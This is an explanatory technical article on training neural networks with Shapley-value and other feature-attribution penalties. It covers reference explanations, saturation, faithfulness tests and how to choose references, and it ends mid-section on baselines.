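# Training neural networks with Shapley-value attributions: penalising disagreement with a reference explanation

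## Shapley attributions and the idea of training on explanations

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Training changes the parameters until the network's outputs come close to the known labels on a set of examples. The task loss measures the remaining error. It depends only on the outputs, so two networks with the same outputs on the training data have the same task loss, even if one relies on a spurious feature, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under other conditions.

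A feature attribution can help to find such reliance. It is a list of numbers, one per input feature, showing how much each feature contributed to the network's output on one input. Attributions began as a tool for inspecting finished models, but since 2017 some researchers have also used them during training. They write down which features should matter, called a reference explanation, and add a term to the loss that grows as the network's attributions depart from it. One way to compute the attributions is with Shapley values, which come from game theory. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls this the most extensively studied method.

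In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) describe a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) in which a model was built to prioritise the care of pneumonia patients. The model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital. Asthma puts pneumonia patients at greater risk, but the asthmatic patients in the data had better outcomes because they had received better care from the start. A hospital that relied on the model would have given these higher-risk patients low priority.

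Ross and colleagues also built Decoy MNIST, a modified version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has a small grey square in a randomly chosen corner, whose shade depends on the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Their network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. On one image of a 7 that the network had labelled a 3, the square was highlighted by two attribution methods, the input gradient (the slope of the output with respect to each pixel) and LIME (which perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs).

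The attribution showed where the fault was here but did not repair it. Ross and colleagues made the attribution itself a target of training.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley devised the value in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Let $N$ be a set of $d$ players, and let $v(S)$ be what a group $S$ of them earns without the others, with $v(\varnothing)=0$. Player $i$ receives

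$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the amount player $i$ adds by joining the group $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the players arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount a player adds over all orders of arrival.

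Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N)$, the earnings of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, so are its shares.

The proof starts with a game that pays 1 if every member of some group $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ get nothing by the dummy property, and players inside it split the 1 equally by symmetry and efficiency. Every other game is a weighted sum of games of this kind, so linearity determines its shares too.

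To apply the rule to a network $f$ and an input $x$, treat the features as players. The difficulty lies in $v(S)$, the output when only the features in $S$ are present, because a network needs a number in every input position. A common solution is a baseline $x'$, a value or set of values that stands in for features treated as absent. The network then runs on a hybrid input, with the features in $S$ at their actual values and the rest at their baseline values:

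$$v(S)=f(x_S;\,x'_{N\setminus S})-f(x').$$

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version Baseline Shapley. Subtracting $f(x')$ sets the empty group's value to zero without changing any attribution. Efficiency now means that the attributions sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, the output on the input minus the output on the baseline. Attribution researchers usually call this property completeness.

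### A two-feature example

A network might have two binary features and the outputs $f(0,0)=0$, $f(1,0)=0.4$, $f(0,1)=0.5$ and $f(1,1)=1$. The input to explain is $(1,1)$ and the baseline is $(0,0)$. The two features can be switched from 0 to 1 in two orders.

| Order of arrival | Added by feature 1 | Added by feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| 2, then 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
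| Average | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The attributions are 0.45 and 0.55, and they sum to 1, as completeness requires. The proof sketch gives the same answer another way. Feature 1 alone contributes 0.4 and feature 2 alone contributes 0.5, which leaves 0.1 that appears only when both are present. Each feature's attribution is its contribution alone plus half of that 0.1.

A different baseline gives different attributions for the same network and input. With the baseline $(1,0)$, feature 1 already has its actual value, so it gets 0, and feature 2 gets $1-0.4=0.6$. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, where moving the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ changes the attributions from one half each to 0 and 1. Both results are correct, but each explains the difference in output from its own baseline, so readers need to know the baseline to interpret them. The choice of baseline can also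 make an explanation more useful. For example, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a refused loan against a baseline that shares the applicant's age, so that only things the applicant could change get credit.

Another way to represent an absent feature is to average over its possible values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods and a software package for estimating Shapley values of machine-learning models. They defined $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$. This keeps the calculation close to realistic inputs, but it can credit a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a network outputs feature 1, and the two features are always equal in the data, half the time $(0,0)$ and half the time $(1,1)$. The average output is 0.5. Learning that either feature equals 1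 raises the expected output to 1, so each feature gets 0.25 at the input $(1,1)$. Baseline Shapley with the baseline $(0,0)$ gives 1 to feature 1 and 0 to feature 2. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, where the conditional version gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

This affects how attributions are interpreted when inspecting a network, but in training it affects what the loss penalises. A penalty on the conditional attribution of feature 2 would increase the loss even for a network that already ignores that feature.

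The uniqueness theorem therefore singles out one way of dividing the credit once somebody has chosen $v$, but it doesn't help with choosing $v$. The theorem's best-known restatement for machine learning also contained a gap. Lundberg and Lee derived the Shapley value from three properties. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness gives zero to absent features. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every group. They claimed that these properties made symmetry redundant, but Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with all three features equal to 1, always adding the features in the order 1, 2, 3 gives the third feature all the credit. This satisfies all three properties, but the Shapley value gives each feature a third. A later thesis, *Mathematically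 rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), restores uniqueness by adding a symmetry condition.

### Putting the attribution into the loss

Suppose the training set for the two-feature network contains only the inputs $(0,0)$, labelled 0, and $(1,1)$, labelled 1. The network above gets both right, and so does a second network that outputs feature 2, with $f(1,0)=0$ and $f(0,1)=1$. The two give the same output on every training example, so no task loss can distinguish them. At $(1,1)$, the attributions to features 1 and 2 are 0.45 and 0.55 for the original network, and 0 and 1 for the second. If an expert knows that feature 1 is spurious, a penalty equal to the square of its attribution distinguishes the networks, because it adds $0.45^2=0.2025$ to the loss of the original and nothing to the loss of the second.

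Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, wrote the general objective as

$$\theta=\operatorname{argmin}_\theta\ \mathcal L(\theta;X,y)+\lambda\,\Omega\big(\Phi(\theta,X)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\mathcal L$ for the task loss on inputs $X$ with labels $y$, and $\Phi(\theta,X)$ for the table of attributions, with one row per example and one column per feature. The function $\Omega$ maps this table to a single number, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that number relative to the task loss. When $\Omega$ grows with the distance between the attributions and a reference explanation, it is a mismatch penalty. Other choices of $\Omega$ need no reference for individual features. For example, Erion and colleagues penalised differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels.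 They called all such penalties attribution priors, because minimising the task loss plus the weighted penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable parameters under a prior belief about what the attributions should look like.

Training computes how the loss changes with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, so the attributions must be differentiable functions of the parameters and quick enough to compute at every step. Exact Shapley values need up to $2^d$ different hybrid inputs for each example, which rules them out for most networks, and the early work used a simpler attribution.

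### The 2017 gradient penalty

People had trained models on marked evidence before. In 2007 Omar Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators to highlight the words that justified a label, and used the highlights to constrain a text classifier of an older type, the support vector machine. Erion and colleagues count the method of Ross and colleagues as the first attribution prior. Its reference explanation is a table $A$ of zeros and ones, in which $A_{ni}=1$ means that feature $i$ should be irrelevant to the prediction for example $n$. The loss is

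$$L=-\sum_{n}\sum_{k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{i}\Big(A_{ni}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{ni}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ on example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The last term is a standard penalty on large parameters. The middle term, which is new, takes the gradient of the summed log-probabilities with respect to each input feature, keeps only the gradients for features marked irrelevant, and squares them.

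An example without annotations has a row of zeros in $A$ and adds nothing to the penalty, so an expert can annotate only part of a dataset. The mask can differ between examples, which suits cases like Decoy MNIST, where the square moves from corner to corner. If $A$ contains only ones, the penalty flattens the network's response to every feature, a technique that Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun had used in 1992 to improve generalisation. The penalty discourages the use of a marked feature without forbidding it. Ross and colleagues preferred this to deleting the marked features because human annotations may be imprecise. In their tests on deliberately confounded data, including Decoy MNIST, the penalised networks recovered the accuracy they would have had without the confound.

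Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients on the relevant features instead, but gave two reasons against it. A relevant feature ought to have a small gradient when the input lies far from the decision boundary, where the network is confident and small changes should not matter. Also, nobody knows in advance how large the gradient ought to be elsewhere. In a two-class network that turns a score into a probability $p$ with the logistic function, for example, the gradient of the probability is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$, so the same feature, used in the same way, has a gradient about 25 times smaller on the confident prediction. By contrast, if the output does not depend on an irrelevant feature at all, that feature's gradient is zero on every input, so an expert can set the target to zero without knowing anything else about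 the network.

### Why a feature that matters can have a zero gradient

Shrinking the gradients of irrelevant features does not guarantee that the network ignores them. The gradient is zero for any feature the network ignores, but it can also be zero because the output rose earlier and then levelled off, which is known as saturation.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example in which the gradient fails to reflect a feature's effect. Let $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, although increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The Shapley value with baseline 0 is $f(2)-f(0)=1$.

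With two inputs, removing one feature at a time can fail just as the gradient does. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network whose output rises with the sum of its inputs until the sum reaches 1, and is flat from there on. At $(1,1)$ both gradients are zero. Setting either input to 0 also leaves the output unchanged, because the other is enough by itself, so removing one feature at a time would give both features zero importance. The Shapley calculation also includes the step from no features to one. Whichever feature is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds 0, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature one half.

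A gradient penalty can therefore leave a marked feature unpenalised. If one of those two inputs is spurious and an expert has marked it, its gradient at $(1,1)$ is already zero, so the penalty is zero and provides no training signal, even though the spurious feature could produce the full output alone. Ross and colleagues reduced one source of this problem by penalising the gradients of log-probabilities. For two classes, the gradient inside their penalty is $(1-2p)$ times the gradient of the difference between the class scores. This stays large on confident predictions, where the probability itself is nearly flat, but vanishes at $p=0.5$. If the scores have gone flat inside the network, as in the two examples above, the log-probabilities are flat too. Ross and colleagues acknowledged that input gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary and capture importance less well than some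 other methods.

Erion and colleagues took saturation as a reason to train on attributions that satisfy completeness. If the output at $x$ differs from the output at the baseline, complete attributions must sum to the difference, so they cannot all be zero. This improves on the gradient, but only to a limited extent, because completeness fixes only the total, and how the total is divided among the features still depends on the method.

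### Plausibility and faithfulness

The approach assumes, as Ross and colleagues stated, that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining the explanations should change the behaviour. This depends on faithfulness, which is how accurately an attribution describes what the model relies on. Plausibility is how closely the attribution agrees with what people consider important. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. An explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it.

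The distinction matters more once an explanation is a training target. When a person has chosen the reference, the mismatch penalty directly rewards plausibility. A good match after training shows that the optimiser reduced the penalty, but it is weak evidence about what the network relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss an extreme case, in which a separate component learns from human-written examples to explain a model's decision in text. Such a component can become very persuasive without any guarantee of faithfulness. Shapley attributions are less exposed to this problem because a fixed formula derives them from the network's outputs. For a given input and baseline, they cannot change unless some of those outputs change. But those outputs include ones on hybrid inputs such as $(1,0)$, which may never occur in the data.

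Faithfulness therefore needs a test of its own. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgement for it: people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. The usual tests intervene on the input and record what happens to the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the supporting evidence, define two of them. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$, and let $r$ be the features that the attribution ranks highest. Then

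$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j,\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j .$$

Comprehensiveness measures how far the prediction falls when the top features are removed, so a high score is good. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when only the top features are kept, so a low score is good. In the two-feature example, with the outputs read as probabilities, feature 2 ranks highest. Removing it gives $f(1,0)=0.4$, so comprehensiveness is 0.6. Keeping only feature 2 gives $f(0,1)=0.5$, so sufficiency is 0.5. An attribution that ranked feature 1 highest would do worse on both, with a comprehensiveness of 0.5 and a sufficiency of 0.6.

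With more features, someone must choose how many count as the top ones. DeYoung and colleagues either take the average number of words that human annotators marked in that dataset, or average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also report scores for a random ranking, because the scores depend on the model as well as on the attribution.

Neither test is conclusive. In the saturated network of Shrikumar and colleagues, removing the top-ranked input does not change the output, so comprehensiveness is zero even for the correct attribution of one half each. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, which is rarely true of a neural network. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may also drop simply because removal produces an input unlike anything in the training data. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude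 that faithfulness is best treated as a matter of degree, and suggest asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

Even so, the tests can distinguish explanations that people find convincing from those that reflect what a model uses. DeYoung and colleagues scored the words in each dataset by applying gradients, LIME and attention (the weights the network places on words when it combines them) to the same trained network. Attention agreed best with the human markings in five of the seven datasets, but it had lower comprehensiveness than either of the other two methods in all seven. On movie reviews, attention had an agreement score of 0.417 and a comprehensiveness of 0.129, compared with 0.280 and 0.187 for LIME.

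## Choosing the reference explanation

Most references come down to two numbers for each feature $i$ of an input: a target $t_i$ that the attribution $\phi_i$ should match, and a weight $w_i$ for how much a departure counts. In its simplest form, the mismatch penalty is then

$$\Omega=\sum_i w_i\,(\phi_i-t_i)^2 .$$

In the irrelevance mask of Ross and colleagues, every target is 0, only the marked features have weight, and the attributions are input gradients. Other references specify more of the targets, which requires more knowledge and creates more chances for error.

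### Masks and fixed targets

Someone who marks a feature as irrelevant is claiming that the output should not depend on it, whatever the rest of the input contains. A mask of irrelevant features often takes little work to make, because one rule can cover a whole dataset. In Decoy MNIST, for example, a person could mark the four corners of every image without looking at any of them. The mask does not specify which of the other features the network should use.

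Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, set target attributions for particular words. They trained a network to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. With ordinary training, it gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085. They set a target of 0 for identity terms such as "gay" and gave all other words zero weight in the penalty. They computed attributions with integrated gradients, which averages each feature's gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the feature's change between the two. Like the Shapley value, this method satisfies completeness.

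After training with the penalty, the two sentences scored 0.141 and 0.144, and the mean attribution of "gay" on the test set fell from 0.272 to 0.000. The network's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on ordinary comments rose slightly, from 0.728 to 0.752. On template sentences that differed only in the identity term, the summed gaps in false positive rates fell from 2.77 to 0.01. Replacing every identity term with one placeholder closed the gaps completely, but it lowered F1 to 0.607. Training with the penalty took 30 minutes instead of one, or six minutes with a coarser average along the line. The penalty applies wherever a listed word occurs, so, as Liu and Avci acknowledge, the network learns to discount an identity term even when somebody uses it as an insult.

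A second experiment set the target attribution of known toxic words to 1, to help a network that had few training examples. This improved accuracy by a wide margin when the network trained on 1% or 5% of the data, but the benefit shrank with more data because the network learned to use those words without help.

A target of 1 is a stronger claim than a target of 0, and completeness can make it impossible to meet. The output is a probability, so the attributions in a comment cannot sum to more than 1. If a comment contains two toxic words, both can have an attribution of 1 only if the attributions of the other words sum to −1 or less. In practice, the penalty moved the attributions towards the target, but they did not reach it. With 5% of the data, the mean attribution of "moron" rose from about 0 to 0.462.

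### Human highlights and importance scores

A highlight is a set of words or image regions that a person has marked as evidence for the label. Highlighting takes work on every example, whereas one list of identity terms can serve a whole dataset. One of the datasets examined in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) has 115,859 Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, but only 1,049 of them have highlights.

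Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, used graded scores instead of yes-or-no marks. Their networks answer questions about images, and each object in an image has a human score for its importance to the answer. They used these scores in two penalties. One penalises low cosine similarity between the human scores and the attributions, which compares their patterns but ignores their scales. The other penalises only the attributions of objects that people scored as unimportant. It turns a highlight into an irrelevance mask, so the network is trained to ignore anything the annotators left out.

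When several annotators mark the same example, their marks have to be combined into one reference explanation. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) compared two ways of doing this on a hate-speech dataset. Keeping every word that any annotator had marked mostly helped the classifiers more than keeping only the words that all of them had marked. This is indirect evidence for Shapley training, because the paper trained attention weights, rather than Shapley values, to match the marked words. Across 14 versions of six tasks, training on marked words raised the average score in six to eight versions, depending on the model.

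A common alternative is to take a vote among annotators. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) keeps a word if at least half of the annotators marked it, which treats a word marked by one annotator in three the same as a word that nobody marked.

### References from other models and methods

Language models can produce highlights at much lower cost, but less accurately. *Learning to Explain* (2026) describes a prompt, refined against 30 hand-marked examples, for marking the important words in film-review sentences. The model found 77% of the words that people considered important, but only 58% of the words it marked were among them.

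*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) takes scores from the behaviour of a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, instead of asking it for highlights. The scores guide the training of RoBERTa-Base, a much smaller network that classifies users' requests. Llama's LIME and SHAP scores correlated at 0.8, and both tended to be higher for words close in meaning to the label. For a request to set an alarm, these would be "set" and "alarm". But "alarm" also appears in requests to check an alarm, so a reference built on it does little to separate the two classes.

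The proposed remedy includes the full list of possible labels in the prompt. The method then deletes random sets of words, records the probability the larger model assigns to the correct label each time, and fits a linear model that gives each word a score. The hybrid reference combines these scores with LIME scores from the larger model and integrated gradients from a RoBERTa network trained on the same task.

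With five training examples per class, the hybrid reference raised accuracy on all three datasets: from 75.56% to 79.09% on HWU64, from 87.99% to 89.69% on Clinc150, and from 74.04% to 78.63% on Banking77. On Banking77, integrated gradients alone did better, at 79.09%. With all the Banking77 training data, accuracy rose from 92.63% to 93.51%, and accuracy on deliberately misleading requests rose from 70.29% to 84.97%. The second gain is harder to interpret because GPT-4o wrote the misleading requests by adding or swapping keywords that the new scoring method had selected, which may favour networks trained on that method's scores.

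Training on a reference explanation from a larger network assumes that the smaller network should rely on the same words, though nobody has checked whether any of those words are spurious. The part of the reference computed with integrated gradients is the least useful for correcting the smaller network's faults, because it comes from a network that learned from the same data and may have picked up the same spurious features.

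Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, did without an outside reference and trained a network so that two attribution methods agree about it. Their method, PEAR, compares the plain gradient $E_1$ with integrated gradients $E_2$:

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}}-\lambda\big[\mu\,s(E_1,E_2)+(1-\mu)\,p(E_1,E_2)\big].$$

Here $p$ is the Pearson correlation, which compares the attribution values, and $s$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares their ranks. $\mu$ sets the balance between them and was 0.75 in most experiments. The published formula has a plus sign in place of the minus, presumably a misprint, because a plus would penalise agreement. Ranks change in jumps, so training uses a smooth approximation to them.

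Schwarzschild and colleagues tested PEAR on three datasets with six or seven features each: Bank Marketing, California Housing and Electricity. On California Housing, the two methods in the loss ordered 96% of feature pairs the same way, up from 87%. Agreement also rose between methods outside the loss, from 56% to 79% for LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. On Electricity, increasing agreement lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

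To check that the attributions were still informative, they added random features with no predictive value. LIME ranked at least one of them among its top five features for 11.8% of Electricity examples after ordinary training and 9.1% after PEAR, so the agreement did not come from meaningless attributions.

PEAR also made the networks more linear. A gradient that hardly changes easily meets the requirement that the gradient at the input resemble the average gradient along the path to it. Schwarzschild and colleagues fitted linear models to the network's output on random planes through the data, and the error of the fit fell as $\lambda$ increased. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, reduced this error by a similar amount but barely improved agreement. Linearity does not guarantee agreement. In a linear model, the gradient with respect to a feature is its coefficient, while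 integrated gradients multiplies the coefficient by the feature's distance from the baseline, so the two can rank features differently.

Agreement between the two methods does not indicate which features should matter. For example, if a network outputs the value of feature 1, which is spurious, then at $(1,1)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$ the methods agree perfectly, and both attribute 1 to feature 1 and 0 to feature 2.

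### Priors that name no target

Sometimes people know how the attributions of different features should relate to each other but not what any of them should be. Erion and colleagues wrote three penalties for such cases. In full, their penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels is

$$\Omega_{\text{pixel}}=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\big|\phi^{\ell}_{i+1,j}-\phi^{\ell}_{i,j}\big|+\big|\phi^{\ell}_{i,j+1}-\phi^{\ell}_{i,j}\big|\Big),$$

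where $\phi^{\ell}_{i,j}$ is the attribution of the pixel at position $(i,j)$ in image $\ell$. The assumption is that adjacent pixels should usually have similar effects on the output. Because the penalty grows with the absolute difference and not its square, it tolerates a few sharp boundaries better than a squared penalty would.

The other two penalties use $\bar\phi_i$, the average size of feature $i$'s attribution over the whole dataset, ignoring signs. For gene data, Erion and colleagues took a network of known interactions, in which $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between genes $i$ and $j$, and penalised linked genes for differing in importance:

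$$\Omega_{\text{graph}}=\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}\,(\bar\phi_i-\bar\phi_j)^2=\bar\phi^{\top}L_G\,\bar\phi .$$

$L_G$ is the graph Laplacian, which has each gene's total link strength on the diagonal and $-W_{ij}$ elsewhere. Because $\bar\phi$ ignores signs, two linked genes can push the prediction in opposite directions without any penalty. Graphs can also supply targets for individual features, as in SHAP-Backprop, which trains an object detector against an expert's knowledge graph.

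The third penalty favours networks that rely on few features:

$$\Omega_{\text{sparse}}=-\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|\bar\phi_i-\bar\phi_j|}{d\,\sum_i\bar\phi_i}=-2G(\bar\phi).$$

$G$ is the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. It is 0 when all $d$ features matter equally and close to 1 when one of many features has all the importance. (The published formula has the number of examples where $d$ should be.)

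The sparsity penalty favours attributions concentrated on one feature, but it doesn't depend on which feature that is. The two-feature network from the previous section, with attributions of 0.45 and 0.55 at $(1,1)$, has a penalty of −0.1. A network that outputs feature 2 has a better penalty of −1, and so does a network that outputs only the spurious feature 1.

Saadallah (2025), in *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models*, proposed two similar terms for SHAP values and tried them on LightGBM, a program that builds a model from many small decision trees. With $N$ examples and $\hat p_{ij}$ as feature $j$'s share of the total absolute attribution on example $i$, the terms are, up to a constant factor in the second,

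$$L_{\text{entropy}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\hat p_{ij}\log\hat p_{ij},\qquad L_{\text{stability}}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)d}\sum_{i<i'}\sum_{j}|\phi_{ij}-\phi_{i'j}| .$$

The entropy term is small when a few features dominate each prediction. Saadallah describes the stability term as a way to keep explanations consistent across similar inputs, but the formula covers every pair of examples, which conflicts with the task. The SHAP values for each input sum to the model's output minus the same average output, so if all inputs had identical attributions, the model would give the same prediction for all of them.

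| Measure | LightGBM | SHAP-guided LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Regression error (RMSE, lower is better) | 11.78 | 11.45 |
| Regression entropy | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Regression stability (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Classification F1 | 0.9141 | 0.9207 |
| Classification entropy | 1.8261 | 1.6542 |
| Classification stability (higher is better) | 0.8647 | 0.8604 |

The figures combine five regression and five classification datasets. Attributions became more concentrated, but measured stability fell slightly on both kinds of task. The regression error is hard to interpret because it pools targets in different units, such as house values and sound levels.

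It is also unclear how the two terms influenced the trees. LightGBM grows each tree from the derivatives of the loss with respect to the current predictions. Saadallah describes computing the full loss after each new tree and updating the model to reduce it, but gives no derivative for either term. Saadallah also recommends choosing the penalty weights that minimise the combined loss, but neither term can be negative, so this rule tends to favour weights of zero. The results are therefore weak evidence about training on SHAP values.

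### What can be wrong with a reference

Human references are limited because people explain why a label is correct, not how a network should compute it. Ying and colleagues describe their human scores as rough answers to the question "why did data point x receive label y". Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, classifies highlights as evidence because they show which words matter but not how those words lead to the label. For example, highlighting "not" and "good" in a review doesn't show that "not" reverses the meaning of "good".

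People may also misreport their own reasons. Tan cites psychology research which found that people's accounts of their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate. Different records of human attention also disagree. In the film-review sentences that *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) examined, agreement between the words people looked at and the words people marked was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) counts treating human explanations as ground truth among the errors in judging attribution methods, and in training the same error also changes the network.

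Highlights also leave out legitimate evidence. Carton and colleagues show a comment with two personal attacks, only one of which the annotator marked. Removing the marked attack lowered a trained classifier's confidence by only 0.001. In one set of film reviews, the annotators were not asked to mark all the evidence, and they marked 11.3% of the words. A penalty that gives every unmarked word a target attribution of 0 would discourage the network from using any evidence in the other 88.7%.

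Reference explanations are even harder to choose for labels that depend on something being absent. On the Wikipedia comments, people marked about 35% of the words in personal attacks but less than 5% in harmless comments, because a harmless comment has nothing to mark. If every word in a harmless comment has a target of 0, completeness requires the network's output on the comment to equal its output on the baseline. The network could then classify the comment as harmless only if it also classified the baseline as harmless.

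Signs cause a separate problem, because a Shapley value is negative when a feature lowers the output, but a highlight has no sign. Take a positive review that reads "The plot is dull but the acting is superb", and suppose the network's attributions for a positive rating are −0.2 for "dull" and 0.6 for "superb". If the annotator marks only words that support the label, "dull" has a target of 0, and the penalty discourages the network from lowering its output because of that word. If the annotator marks all words that express sentiment, "dull" has a target of 1, and its squared error rises from 0.04 to 1.44. Tan found both kinds of instruction in existing sentiment datasets.

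Comparing absolute values would avoid this, but then a network that treated "dull" as praise would match the reference as well as one that treated it as criticism. A signed reference is better where one exists. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, for example, includes word ratings that range from very negative to very positive.

The signs of attributions are also harder to get right than the locations of important regions. *IECLA* (2026) presents a system that estimates how each region of an image contributes to its emotional effect. When human annotations replaced a reference made by vision-language models, agreement on the most important regions fell only slightly, but the correlation of signed scores fell more.

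### A procedure for choosing

1. Start with the fault that the penalty should fix. If people can name a spurious feature, mark it as irrelevant and give everything else a weight of zero. This needs the least knowledge and puts no direct penalty on legitimate evidence. The feature should be irrelevant in every context, however. If it matters in some, as identity terms do when people use them as insults, mark it one example at a time.

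2. Use highlights when nobody can name the spurious features but people can recognise good evidence. Ask for all the evidence, not only the most important part, and ask separately for evidence against the label. Describe the baseline in the question: "Compared with an empty review, does this word make a positive rating more or less likely?" Then ask which features should have no effect at all, because an unmarked word might be irrelevant, redundant or overlooked. Tan also recommends publishing the full instructions, since small differences in wording change what people mark.

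3. Record three answers for each feature: relevant, irrelevant and unknown. Unknown features get a weight of zero. Keep every annotator's answers instead of a single vote. If four out of five annotators call a word irrelevant and the fifth marks it as evidence, treat it as unknown. This follows the finding of Kamp and colleagues that disputed words are often worth keeping, and the stored answers allow a different rule later.

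4. Avoid positive numerical targets unless there is a reason for the exact number. If people know only that one feature should matter more than another, record the order. If numbers are necessary, check that they can add up to the difference between the output on the input and the output on the baseline.

5. Before relying on a reference from another model, have people mark a sample of the same examples and compare. Look especially at words that predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task, because the other model may rely on them too.

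6. Use smoothness, graph or sparsity penalties when the available knowledge concerns relations between features. None of them can identify a spurious feature, so combine them with a mask if there is one to exclude.

7. Make a random reference with the same number of marked features, so that a later comparison can show whether the content of the real one made any difference.

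## Computing Shapley values inside a training step

A mismatch penalty requires new attributions at every training step, and computing exact Shapley values for $d$ features takes up to $2^d$ hybrid inputs per example. Ying and colleagues treated the objects in an image as features, with 15 or 36 objects per image depending on the dataset. That means up to 32,768 hybrid inputs per image for 15 objects and about 69 billion for 36.

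Training must also work out how the attributions respond to the parameters $\theta$. For the squared penalty from the previous section,

$$\frac{\partial\Omega}{\partial\theta}=2\sum_i w_i(\phi_i-t_i)\,\frac{\partial\phi_i}{\partial\theta}.$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a weighted sum of outputs on hybrid inputs, so its derivative is the same weighted sum of those outputs' derivatives. Every hybrid input therefore needs a forward pass to compute the output and a backward pass to compute the output's derivative with respect to the parameters. The intermediate results of the forward pass take up memory until the backward pass has used them.

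Kernel SHAP reduces the computation by estimating the attributions from a small sample of hybrid inputs. Expected gradients averages gradients instead. Other researchers have built the attributions into the network. Each approach first requires choosing how to represent an absent feature.

### Choosing a baseline for training

A feature that already has its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, which can make a penalty on that attribution ineffective. Suppose an expert wants a network to ignore a black mark on some X-ray images, and the baseline is a black image. The mark's attribution is zero whatever the network's parameters are, so the penalty on it and the penalty's gradient are also zero, and the network can keep relying on the mark.

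Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, found this bias in an image classifier. Dark regions of an image got low attributions with a single baseline of zeros, but relevant dark regions also got credit when the baselines were 1,000 randomly chosen images.

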